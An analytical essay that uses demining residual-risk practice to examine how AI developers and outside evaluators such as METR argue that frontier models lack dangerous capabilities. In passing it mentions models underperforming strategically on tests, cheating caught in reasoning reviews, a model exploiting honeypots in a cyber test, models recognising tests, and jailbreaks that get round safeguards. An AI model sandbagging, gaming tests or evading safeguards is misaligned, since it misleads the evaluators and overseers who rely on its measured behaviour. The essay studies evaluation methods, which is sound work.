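A country can also manage residual risk without calculating it. *Residual Risk Management* (2020), a technical note that GICHD compiled for the United Nations, defines tolerable risk as "risk which is accepted in a given context based on current values of society". Some risks are low enough to need no action, and others are clearly unacceptable. For those in between, an authority should apply the test of all reasonable effort.

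One argument for this approach is that the data for a calculation may not exist. According to the note, contamination nobody knows about is hard to predict. Another argument is that risk changes when people use the land differently. A search deep enough for existing farming may be too shallow once farmers bring in heavier machinery or builders dig foundations. An authority with good records can review the risk when this happens, while an old estimate may give false reassurance.

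Some decisions also depend on law and values. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines requires its members to clear all known mined areas, even where the expected loss is small. Valentine and Hartung acknowledge that a community may find a single missed mine unacceptable, no matter how unlikely an accident is.

Schoeck, who was then advising a company that developed demining equipment, insisted that the aim must be zero risk and that a machine could achieve this on farmland by milling all of the soil. Smith disagrees that machines can do this and describes a tiller in Jordan that pushed mines deeper into the sand.

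A judgement made without numbers can hide the assumption that matters most. In Brown's fictitious example from 1999, a country has 1,200 km² of mined land and 120 casualties a year. Manual teams can clear 100 km² a year and remove 99.6% of the mines. Machines can clear 300 km² a year at half the cost per square kilometre, but remove only 95%. Over 20 years, the manual programme has almost 800 casualties and the mechanical one about half as many, because the machines finish eight years sooner.

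People stay away from land they believe is mined and return when someone declares it clear, so partial clearance can increase the risk, as Keeley notes. Brown does not account for this, and assumes that casualties fall in proportion to the mines removed. An authority that had simply judged 95% "tolerable" might not have considered how many people would return either. With Brown's other figures, the mechanical programme loses its advantage if people use the land about five times as much after clearance as before.

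### What a percentage omits about an AI model

As with the 99.6% standard, what remains matters more than the percentage removed. Suppose a developer trains a model to forget how to carry out an attack, and its success rate on test tasks falls from 40% to 0.4%. The developer could say it had removed 99% of the capability, but the model would be just as capable on these tasks as a weaker one that had always scored 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker who can make 500 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

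A pass mark can also be too generous, like the limit that Trevelyan criticised. If a developer accepts any model that fails at least 95% of the tests, the developer should find out how a model known to be dangerous would score. If the dangerous model fails 97%, it would be accepted too, so meeting the pass mark doesn't show that a model lacks the dangerous capability.

Neither percentage is an estimate of residual risk. The technical note explains that explosives pose a risk only where somebody's activity can disturb them. For an AI model, the risk similarly depends on who can use it, what they intend to do and how much harm they could cause. A simple estimate of the expected yearly harm is

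*R* = *P* × *N* × *m* × *u* × *H*

All the inputs in the table are assumed for illustration and do not describe any real model.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| *P*, probability that the model has the capability despite a clean test | 1.5% |
| *N*, number of users | 10 million |
| *m*, share of users who attempt the attack in a year | 1 in a million |
| *u*, increase in each attacker's chance of success if the model has the capability | 2 percentage points |
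| *H*, harm from one successful attack | $50 million |

These figures give ten attackers a year. If the model has the capability, it causes an average of 0.2 additional successful attacks a year, or $10 million of harm. Multiplying by the 1.5% chance that it has the capability gives an expected harm of $150,000 a year.

Capability tests are most directly relevant to *P* and can help to estimate *u*, but they cannot measure how many users are criminals. If one user in 100,000 attempted the attack, the expected harm would be $1.5 million even with the same test results. If *m*, *u* and *H* could each be three times higher or lower than assumed, the estimate would range from about $5,600 to $4 million. Restricting the model to 1,000 customers with the same share of attackers would reduce the original estimate to $15, if nobody else got access.

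The average also obscures how the risk from an AI model differs from the risk from mines. A mine can explode only once, and a country with thousands of cleared fields can expect good and bad luck to partly even out. But all users of an AI model have access to the same capability, and one person's attack does not use it up. In this example, there is a 98.5% chance that the capability causes no harm and a 1.5% chance that it causes an average of $10 million of harm every year until somebody stops it.

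Two risks with the same expected harm can also differ greatly in their worst outcomes. If a successful attack caused $50 billion of harm but was a thousand times less likely, the expected harm would still be $150,000 a year, but a government could reasonably tolerate the first risk and reject the second. *Residual Risk Management* advises authorities to consider events with an extremely high impact however unlikely they seem.

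## What developers and outside evaluators have concluded about real models

Evaluators who test a model for a dangerous capability usually publish one of three conclusions. They found no evidence of the capability, they cannot rule it out, or they rule it out. These conclusions justify very different decisions about release. In 2026, Anthropic and METR publicly disagreed about which conclusion fitted much the same data.

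### Three conclusions from a clean test

The statement "We found no evidence of it" doesn't tell readers how good the search was. Suppose two evaluators start with a prior probability of 10% that a model has the capability, and neither finds it. One used a test that detects the capability 20% of the time when it is present, and the other used a test that detects it 90% of the time. Both can truthfully write that they found no evidence, but the chance that the model has the capability is still 8.2% after the weak test, compared with 1.1% after the strong one.

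"We rule it out" means that the remaining chance that the model has the capability is low enough for the decision at hand. If the developer can tolerate a 2% chance, the evaluator with the strong test can rule the capability out.

An evaluator with a weak test has to write "we cannot rule it out" about a dangerous capability. An evaluator who saw alarming scores would write the same thing, so readers can't tell from the phrase whether the model scored high or the test was weak.

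### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its safety policy required a higher level of protection for any model that reached a capability threshold, in this case for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic explained when it announced its decision that the policy also required this protection if the company had not yet determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

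Anthropic applied AI Safety Level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4, though it wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model's capabilities required them. These protections defend against sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. It had released all its earlier models under Level 2, which included training them to refuse dangerous CBRN requests.

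Anthropic reached firmer conclusions in the same release. It ruled out the need for any level above 3. It also released a sister model, Claude Sonnet 4, under Level 2, according to the two models' system card (the report that accompanies a release). By its own rule, Anthropic must have judged Sonnet 4 far enough below the threshold.

Anthropic described the Level 3 protections for Opus 4 as a precaution that its policy allowed, but read literally, the policy seems to have required them. This affects when the protections can be removed, because a company can withdraw a voluntary precaution whenever it likes but should keep a required one until somebody shows that the model is far enough below the threshold. Anthropic said it would keep testing and might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

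Anthropic's rule treated a model as hazardous until tests showed otherwise, whereas the United Nations standard for demining requires evidence of contamination before anyone records a field as hazardous. The difference seems justified because most fields have never held a mine, while each new model tends to be more capable than the last. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it expected its next models to be increasingly likely to meet the threshold.

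Once Anthropic could not show that its model lacked the dangerous capability, it needed evidence about its safeguards. It set up classifiers, which are separate AI filters that check what goes into and comes out of the model. They were aimed at long, step-by-step help with weapons rather than single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic also expected people to find new jailbreaks, or ways around the safeguards, and planned to detect and fix them quickly. To protect the model's weights, it used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems, which hinders theft because the weights are a very large file.

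OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's policy sets a "High" threshold in biology for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but rated it High as a precaution and added the safeguards that go with that rating. A less cautious developer could have cited the same lack of definitive evidence to justify releasing the system without those safeguards.

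### gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models with published weights. Because the weights were public, OpenAI could not rely on safeguards as it had for ChatGPT agent, and had to argue that the models lacked the capability.

OpenAI's researchers therefore fine-tuned the larger model for harm in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might, then tested it. They concluded that even this version did not reach the High threshold. It scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below High. METR reviewed the method and in October 2025 published its recommendations and OpenAI's response to them.

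This claim to have ruled something out rests on further training, which was the most dependable kind of elicitation in the experiments with password-locked models. The comparison with o3 is less secure, because any mistake OpenAI made in rating o3 would carry over to it.

OpenAI also compared the fine-tuned model with other open-weight models and found that it added little to what attackers could already download. This comparison, like a similar one by O'Brien and colleagues, cannot support an inability argument. If every developer argued this way, each could release a slightly more dangerous model than the last. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

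A mistake is also harder to correct once a model's weights are public. If Anthropic had underestimated Opus 4's capabilities, it could have tightened the filters the next day. OpenAI cannot recall gpt-oss, so its conclusion has to hold against whatever training methods and tools people invent later.

### Which capabilities developers still claim are absent

By 2026, Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing novel weapons.

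Anthropic no longer claims that its strongest models lack CB-1. It judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed that threshold, according to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the model's system card. In a September 2026 system card, the company concluded outright that Claude Mythos 5.1 had the capability. About 16 months earlier, its position on roughly the same capability had been "not yet determined".

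Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the CB-2 threshold. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion about the newer model by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly across the evaluations, and Opus 5.5 did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic thought had kept the earlier model below the threshold.

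Naming the model's weaknesses makes this a better argument than a report that nobody found the capability. Evaluators of the next model can check whether it has the same weaknesses, and the claim fails if it doesn't. But an attacker may be able to work around a weakness, for example by hiring someone with the skills the model lacks. The argument therefore also needs evidence that those skills are hard to get elsewhere.

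The age of the tests is another concern. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had used expert red-teamers, automated tests and two "uplift trials", which measure how much a model helps people with a task. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the decision on Mythos 5.1, noted that as far as it knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 was an RNA design task introduced in May 2026. That would make the automated tests at least three months old when Anthropic applied them to a stronger model. Old tests can still be useful, but developers need harder ones as models approach the maximum scores on existing tests.

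Anthropic uses weaker wording for cyberattacks, saying it sees "no indication" that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive capabilities. But the model equalled or beat both Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 on every cyber evaluation in the system card. As well as testing the model, Anthropic temporarily gave the model's cyber safeguards a wider margin against jailbreaks.

OpenAI has published a cyber result that shows how a single test can mix capability with propensity. The trade publication R&D World reports that the simulated hacking test included honeypots, or decoy targets, which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit in 56% of samples. A later OpenAI model, Astra, avoided the decoys and legitimately solved 1.3% of samples. Avoiding the decoys is evidence about what Astra tends to do, while the solve rate, low but not zero, is evidence about what it can do. The average solve rate alone isn't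 enough to tell whether repeated attempts would help an attacker. If Astra had an independent 1.3% chance on each attempt at a task, it would have a 73% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. If it instead always solved a few easy tasks and never solved the rest, more attempts would not help.

The table sets out the main conclusions in the developers' own terms.

| Model | Capability | Developer's conclusion | What it amounts to |
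|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Help with CBRN weapons | "Not yet determined" | Cannot rule it out |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Helping a novice cause severe biological harm | Rated High as a precaution | Cannot rule it out |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | High capability in biology or cyber | Not reached, even after fine-tuning for harm | Ruled out |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) | Has the capability | Present |
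| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Novel weapons (CB-2) | Falls short, "with some uncertainty" | Ruled out, with a reservation |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Novel cyber offence | "No indication" | No evidence found |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Replacing Anthropic's researchers | "Far from substituting" | Ruled out |

These categories are also becoming less important in Anthropic's decisions. The February 2026 version of its policy puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall judgement of risk, which the company publishes in regular risk reports. The case about misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims. Only one, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is an inability claim. Others concern what the models tend to do, how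 well Anthropic could limit the damage and whether it has considered the right threats. Anthropic lists among the limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

Spreading the case over several claims means that one error need not invalidate it, but also makes it harder for an outsider to tell what result would have changed the decision.

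The August report also lists changes that Anthropic had made to two thresholds in its policy, for automated AI research and novel weapons. A developer may have good reasons to redefine a threshold, but doing so can change a finding from "present" to "absent" when the model itself has not changed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a weakened commitment.

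### Where safeguards have replaced inability

In November 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), strong cyber and biology safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to everyone, while organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos. Since the two have the same abilities, an inability argument that held for one would hold for the other. If Fable is safe to offer to everyone and Mythos is not, the difference must come from the safeguards.

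The previous version, Fable 5.1, passed flagged questions about life-science research to a different model, Claude Opus 5. This safeguard makes the answers safer only if Opus 5 lacks the dangerous capability or has adequate safeguards of its own, and somebody has to test that too.

Safeguards can also fail for reasons that no capability test would reveal. Anthropic introduced its biology filters in May 2025, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they did not run on chats with the company's contractors until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report. A commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company then raised its past rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". Throughout those eleven months, the filters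 could have given excellent results in a test even though they weren't running on the contractor chats. Deminers avoid a similar mistake by testing the whole search, including the record-keeping, as well as the detector.

### Has AI doubled the pace of AI research?

The longest public disagreement between Anthropic and METR concerns AI research and development (R&D). The worry is that AI systems will speed up work on their own successors until people can no longer keep the results safe. A developer could claim either that a model cannot replace human researchers or that AI has not greatly accelerated research. The first claim does not establish the second, because a model that cannot replace any researcher could still make all of them much faster.

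Anthropic and METR largely agree that recent models probably cannot replace the people who do AI R&D. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was well below its human engineers and was improving along the expected trend. METR (2026) tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 and found it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR was uncertain, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI R&D.

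In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was an internal survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that R&D could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated. METR added in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report relied heavily on evidence that the public could not see.

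These objections are reasons to think that Anthropic's evidence was weak or did not support its conclusion, but they do not show that the conclusion was false. Barrett and colleagues would call them undermining and undercutting defeaters, respectively. The objection about acceleration before full automation proved the most important, because by the summer Anthropic had a threshold for such acceleration.

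Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the terms of this threshold, which took effect in July. Anthropic meets it when two things are true:

- The company observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The cause is plausibly AI doing research work, and not faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

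In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version, which METR also read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

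Only the public version ruled the factor out. An estimate of 1.97 is below two, just as a model's score can be one point below its threshold. If the uncertainty is much larger than the gap, neither result establishes which side of the threshold the true value is on.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger does. A developer who treats the threshold as the point where harm begins will be tempted to dispute very small differences in measurement.

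In the September system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic worded its claim more carefully, writing that its internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". The words "sustained" and "AI-attributable" both limit the claim. It could still be true if the pace of progress had doubled for only a few months, or had doubled for a year partly for reasons other than AI.

### METR's estimate

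According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR published its own measurement in November, using Anthropic's version of an index that merges many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

By the usual statistical standard, METR would have needed an interval entirely below two to rule out a doubling, or entirely above two to establish one. This interval contains two, so the index alone supports neither conclusion.

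Other choices in the analysis gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. After also considering its other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

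METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain. If progress is now twice as fast as before, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast, since it contributed 80% of an increase equal to the old rate. For AI alone to have doubled the rate, overall progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast as before. Anthropic's September sentence could therefore have been true even if METR's estimate was exactly right.

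METR's baseline was the rate of progress from March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If AI was already helping noticeably in 2025, METR's baseline is too high and its ratio understates the acceleration since then. If progress was unusually fast during some earlier period, the threshold is harder to reach than the ratio suggests.

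Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thought the published evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The threshold covers expected as well as observed progress. This is cautious, because a developer can't wait for conclusive data when what it is measuring may double in a year. It also makes it harder to claim that a model lacks the capability, since Anthropic has to show both that progress has not doubled and that it has no reason to expect a doubling.

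### What outside evaluators get to see

An outside evaluator can find errors a developer missed or chose not to mention, but only in the material the developer provides. METR's access to Anthropic varied widely within a few months.

| METR's work in 2026 | What it could examine | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1 before release | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten business days of access to the model | Could review and edit the text, which METR then approved |
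| Review of the August section on misalignment | The company's internal risk report | Could redact or veto the review |
| Assessment of AI R&D acceleration | About eleven weeks of internal data and some 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it and supplemented this with its own tests. METR had ten days of access, which is a short time to elicit a model's best performance, so a failure in its tests would be weak evidence that the model lacks a capability. The access did include the model's visible reasoning, which gives evaluators a chance to notice if a model is failing on purpose.

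*Progress Report June-August 2025* (METR, 2025) describes METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. An AI system reviewed the model's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming strategically. The review also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. An evaluator needs such answers because only the developer knows some of the facts that could invalidate a test, but the answers are still claims by the party with the most to gain.

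In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the document alone and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to block publication but made no redactions. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but changed none of their conclusions. Such a review can show whether an argument is coherent, but not whether its evidence is accurate.

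The assessment of AI R&D went much deeper. METR devoted the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to it for eleven weeks. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone with data only on public models could argue that capability had jumped once, with no lasting change in pace. Data on internal models made that argument much harder to defend, and including the newest of them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An outsider who studies only released models may therefore be measuring an earlier stage of the technology, and could conclude that a capability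 is absent when the developer's internal models already have it.

Readers cannot check most of the findings in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

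This arrangement is better than redacting text without saying so, because readers know roughly what is missing. But METR also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it. Other experts could help most with this kind of evidence, but they cannot see it.

The redactions make it especially hard to assess METR's claim that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further over the next year. The value of a search that found nothing depends on where METR looked and how hard, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes. He would have preferred fewer redactions but thought them acceptable in exchange for the report.

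The UK's AI Security Institute reports how far each model got in its cyber tests with a given token budget, so readers don't have to rely as much on anyone's overall judgement. A reader who thinks a developer set its threshold too high can compare those results with a stricter threshold.

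## What turns up after release

Mines that turn up on released land test a deminer's claim more directly than a repeat inspection does, because they don't depend on the search method. An inspector with a metal detector can miss the same plastic mine that the deminers missed, but a plough can set it off whatever it is made of. Such finds also test decisions that inspectors never revisit, such as leaving a hillside off the list of suspected areas.

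But finds undercount what remains. A mine comes to light only if somebody disturbs or sees it, and it enters the records only if somebody reports it:

recorded finds per year = *M* × *s* × *e* × *r*

Here *M* is the number of mines left, *s* the share of them on land that people use, *e* the yearly chance that this use exposes a given mine, and *r* the chance that somebody reports an exposed mine. If 100 mines remain, 40% of them are on land in use, the yearly chance of exposure is 10%, and the chance of a report is 50%, the authority will record two finds a year on average. If nobody uses a field, years without a find there are no evidence that it is free of mines.

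Reporting is weak even when someone is hurt. International demining standards require an investigation whenever explosives harm an employee, a visitor or a local person, and require the report to be available to others. *Accidents and field medical provision* notes that the standards don't make clear who should receive these reports, and that organisations have shared few of them recently.

### Countries that declared completion

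Algeria declared in February 2017 that it had cleared its mined areas, as the treaty banning anti-personnel mines requires. According to Landmine Monitor's *Contamination & Clearance 20-Year Overview* (2019), army units found and destroyed 668 "isolated" mines between December 2016 and October 2018, or about 30 a month. Some of these may have been found before the declaration, since the count starts two months earlier.

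The word "isolated" matters legally. Landmine Monitor considers Algeria compliant with the treaty because it reports isolated mines and destroys them within the year. Algeria regards its remaining contamination as residual and has no current deadline for clearing it, although Mine Action Review's *The Siem Reap-Angkor Action Plan (SRAAP)* (2025) reports that Algeria has dealt with previously unknown mined areas since completing clearance. The total of 668 doesn't show whether the mines were isolated. If they lay singly and far apart, surveyors could hardly have predicted them, but if many lay together, the surveyors overlooked minefields.

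Other countries have had similar surprises. Burundi declared completion in 2014 and found four isolated mines between 2017 and 2019. Germany, Greece, Hungary, Montenegro and Mozambique all discovered suspected areas after declaring themselves free of mines, and have since cleared or checked them. Jordan declared completion in 2012, then found more contamination in the Jordan Valley and along its border with Syria. Including Algeria, these are eight of the 31 treaty members that had reported clearing all their mines by 2019. Mauritania declared itself mine-free in 2017, but Mine Action Review listed it as affected in 2025.

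A national declaration covers thousands of fields and all the land that nobody suspected, so a single mine anywhere can contradict it. The share of released fields that contain mines can therefore be far below a quarter. If a country has released 5,000 fields and each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of containing a missed mine, the chance that all of them are clear is only 0.7%. A developer's claim that a model has no dangerous capabilities of any kind can likewise be contradicted by a single one.

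Some later explosions are not evidence about the original search, because the devices were planted after it. Nigeria declared in 2011 that it had cleared all known anti-personnel mines, but the armed group Boko Haram has since planted new devices in the northeast. Tunisia declared its clearance complete in 2009, and according to Landmine Monitor, the improvised devices that later caused casualties there were probably new. An investigator has to establish the age of a device before counting it against a declaration.

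### Missed in the search or never suspected

On 30 November 2026, Croatia's interior minister, Davor Božinović, announced that the country had finished demining all known suspected areas. Glas Slavonije's *Božinović* (2026) reports that the work took almost three decades and cost more than €1.2 billion. The claim does not cover any mined areas that remain unknown.

In June, archaeologists and workers near Vukovar found three mines in about ten days, although the county already counted as cleared. Dnevnik.hr's *U Slavoniji tijekom radova pronađene tri mine* (2026) reports that a digger unearthed the third, an anti-tank mine used by the Yugoslav army, and that nobody was hurt. Experts told the outlet that there were no real guarantees, especially with modern mines, which are hard to find with metal detectors. The article doesn't mention whether anyone had searched the site, so it's unclear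 whether deminers missed the mines or surveyors never suspected them.

The difference determines what the authority should do next:

| Where the mine was | What probably went wrong | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Searched ground, within the agreed depth | The search missed it | Other land that the same team searched with the same equipment |
| Searched ground, below the agreed depth | Nothing, but the depth may no longer suit the land's use | Other places where people now dig deeper |
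| Suspected land released without a full search | The evidence for releasing it was misleading | Land released on the word of the same informants or records |
| Land that nobody had recorded as suspect | The survey overlooked it | Neighbouring land, and people the surveyors never asked |

Making this distinction requires good records of what happened to each piece of land. HMA Global SOPs' *Releasing Land* (2018), a set of procedures for demining organisations, reserves "cleared" for land that a team has searched completely to a stated depth. Land released on other evidence is only "presumed clear". If an explosive item is later found on either kind of land, the find is a "demining incident", which the organisation must investigate so that it can correct the error.

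Even countries that are still clearing mines often find contamination that nobody suspected. In 2024, the known extent of contamination grew in seven members of the Mine Ban Treaty because they identified previously unknown affected land, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025).

### Why deminers miss mines

The best public record of missed mines is the Database of Demining Accidents (DDAS), which Andy Smith started in 1998. Its *Missed-mine accident/incident* lists more than 150 records of accidents and incidents on ground already searched and supposedly cleared. It attributes them to unsuitable equipment, poor training and other management failings, and mistakes by deminers. Most victims in the database are deminers and their supervisors, so these records mainly cover ground where demining staff were still present. They are good evidence of how searches fail, but not of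 how often farmers find mines after handover.

Smith reports in *The Database of Demining Accidents* that 58% of missed-mine accidents between 2005 and 2010 involved mines that someone had missed with a metal detector. This doesn't show that detectors are worse than dogs or machines, because deminers may have used detectors on most of the land. According to the accident reports, some deminers had adjusted their detectors wrongly and so could not detect the mines they were looking for. In *Three major failings of the ICBL*, Smith recalls that a United Nations programme in Mozambique in 1996 issued a detector that could not find mines with very little metal.

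Missed-mine accidents became much less common relative to other accidents in 2005–2010. According to DDAS, the likely reason is a new generation of detectors that adjust for the soil. Smith also cites better training. If this is right, land searched with the older detectors deserves less confidence than land searched later, even if both have the same certificate. An authority that learns of a weakness in an old method can use its records to find other fields where teams relied on that method.

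Smith warns that the database cannot prove much statistically, because it is missing many accidents and depends on the honesty of the investigators. Some organisations conceal accidents out of loyalty to colleagues or to protect a victim's insurance payment. One DDAS record is tentatively labelled both as a device found in a "cleared" area and as an inadequate investigation. When the investigation is inadequate, people may never learn why the search failed.

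### From clearance to a response service

Every country eventually stops searching for mines. *Residual Risk Management* describes a shift from proactive work, in which teams survey and clear suspected areas, to a reactive service that responds when somebody reports an explosive. A police or army unit usually takes over from the international organisations. Returning to a site later would roughly double the cost of logistics and support, so teams have a reason to search thoroughly the first time.

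In Croatia, the police first check whether a find lies in an area that deminers had reported as cleared. If it does, the authorities may put the land back on the list of suspected areas and investigate the clearance. If the find is outside any recorded area, the police search the surroundings and ask witnesses what else might be there. When the note appeared in 2020, Croatia planned to hand the mine action database to the interior ministry after proactive clearance ended in 2026.

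Where there is a response service, a rise in recorded finds may also mean that people are reporting more, not that the land has become more dangerous. In Vietnam's Quang Tri province, army teams answered more than 400 emergency requests in 2019. Residents often approach a team already at work to report other explosives nearby, and the number of tasks rose dramatically as the teams became more capable.

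### When the use of land changes

Deminers searched Cam Lo, a district of Quang Tri, to Vietnam's national depth of 30 cm. In *The Challenge of Long-term Risk Management in Mine Action*, White considers this land safe for its present farming but wants a new risk review before anyone builds on it. For cluster munitions, Laos searches to 25 cm and Cambodia to 20 cm.

In Germany, landowners are responsible for this review. Before digging, they must investigate the danger, using data and advice from the state's mine action centre, and they usually pay a commercial company for any clearance. The check therefore happens just before digging raises the risk, but it works only if earlier teams recorded where they searched, how deep they searched and what they found.

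Large aircraft bombs need special attention because they can lie far below the usual search depth. White scores risks by likelihood *x* and impact *y*, each from 1 to 5. Multiplying the two would give a very unlikely but devastating explosion a score of 5, which counts as broadly acceptable. For large bombs, White suggests *xy* + 2*y*, which raises the score to an unacceptable 15. The extra weight reflects a judgement about how much worse a disaster is than a series of small accidents. This formula also puts almost half of all possible combinations in the unacceptable range, so an authority that adopts it must be ready to investigate many sites where there is no bomb.

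### How a released model becomes more capable

Better elicitation reveals abilities that were already latent in a model and gives attackers a way to exploit them. Further training can add abilities the model never had. A model may therefore be safe when its developer releases it and dangerous a year later.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that improve a model after its original training. The techniques include teaching it to use tools, writing better prompts, building software that organises its reasoning, choosing the best of many answers, and training it further on better data. To compare them, they calculated a compute-equivalent gain:

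CEG = *C*′ / *C*

*C* is the training compute of the original model, and *C*′ is the training compute that a model without the technique would need to match the improved one. For example, Toolformer's developers trained the 6.7-billion-parameter model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and about 20 times the training compute, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

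| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on some tests | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Software that runs the model as an agent | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |

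Most of the techniques improved performance on a particular task by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations could match, on that task, one trained at the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, even though its own training compute was only a fifth of the threshold.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains were also uneven. Training a model to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on tests of instruction following, but none on many other language tests. This unevenness makes the large figures misleading as measures of general usefulness, but it is less reassuring for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker may need an improvement at only one task.

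Developers have since built many of these techniques into their models before release, so attackers gain nothing further by adding them, but a larger token budget can still help. In AISI's more recent *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only when evaluators raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI cautions that the result may not hold outside cybersecurity, that success at any budget is partly luck, and that it cannot fully separate the model's contribution from that of the surrounding software.

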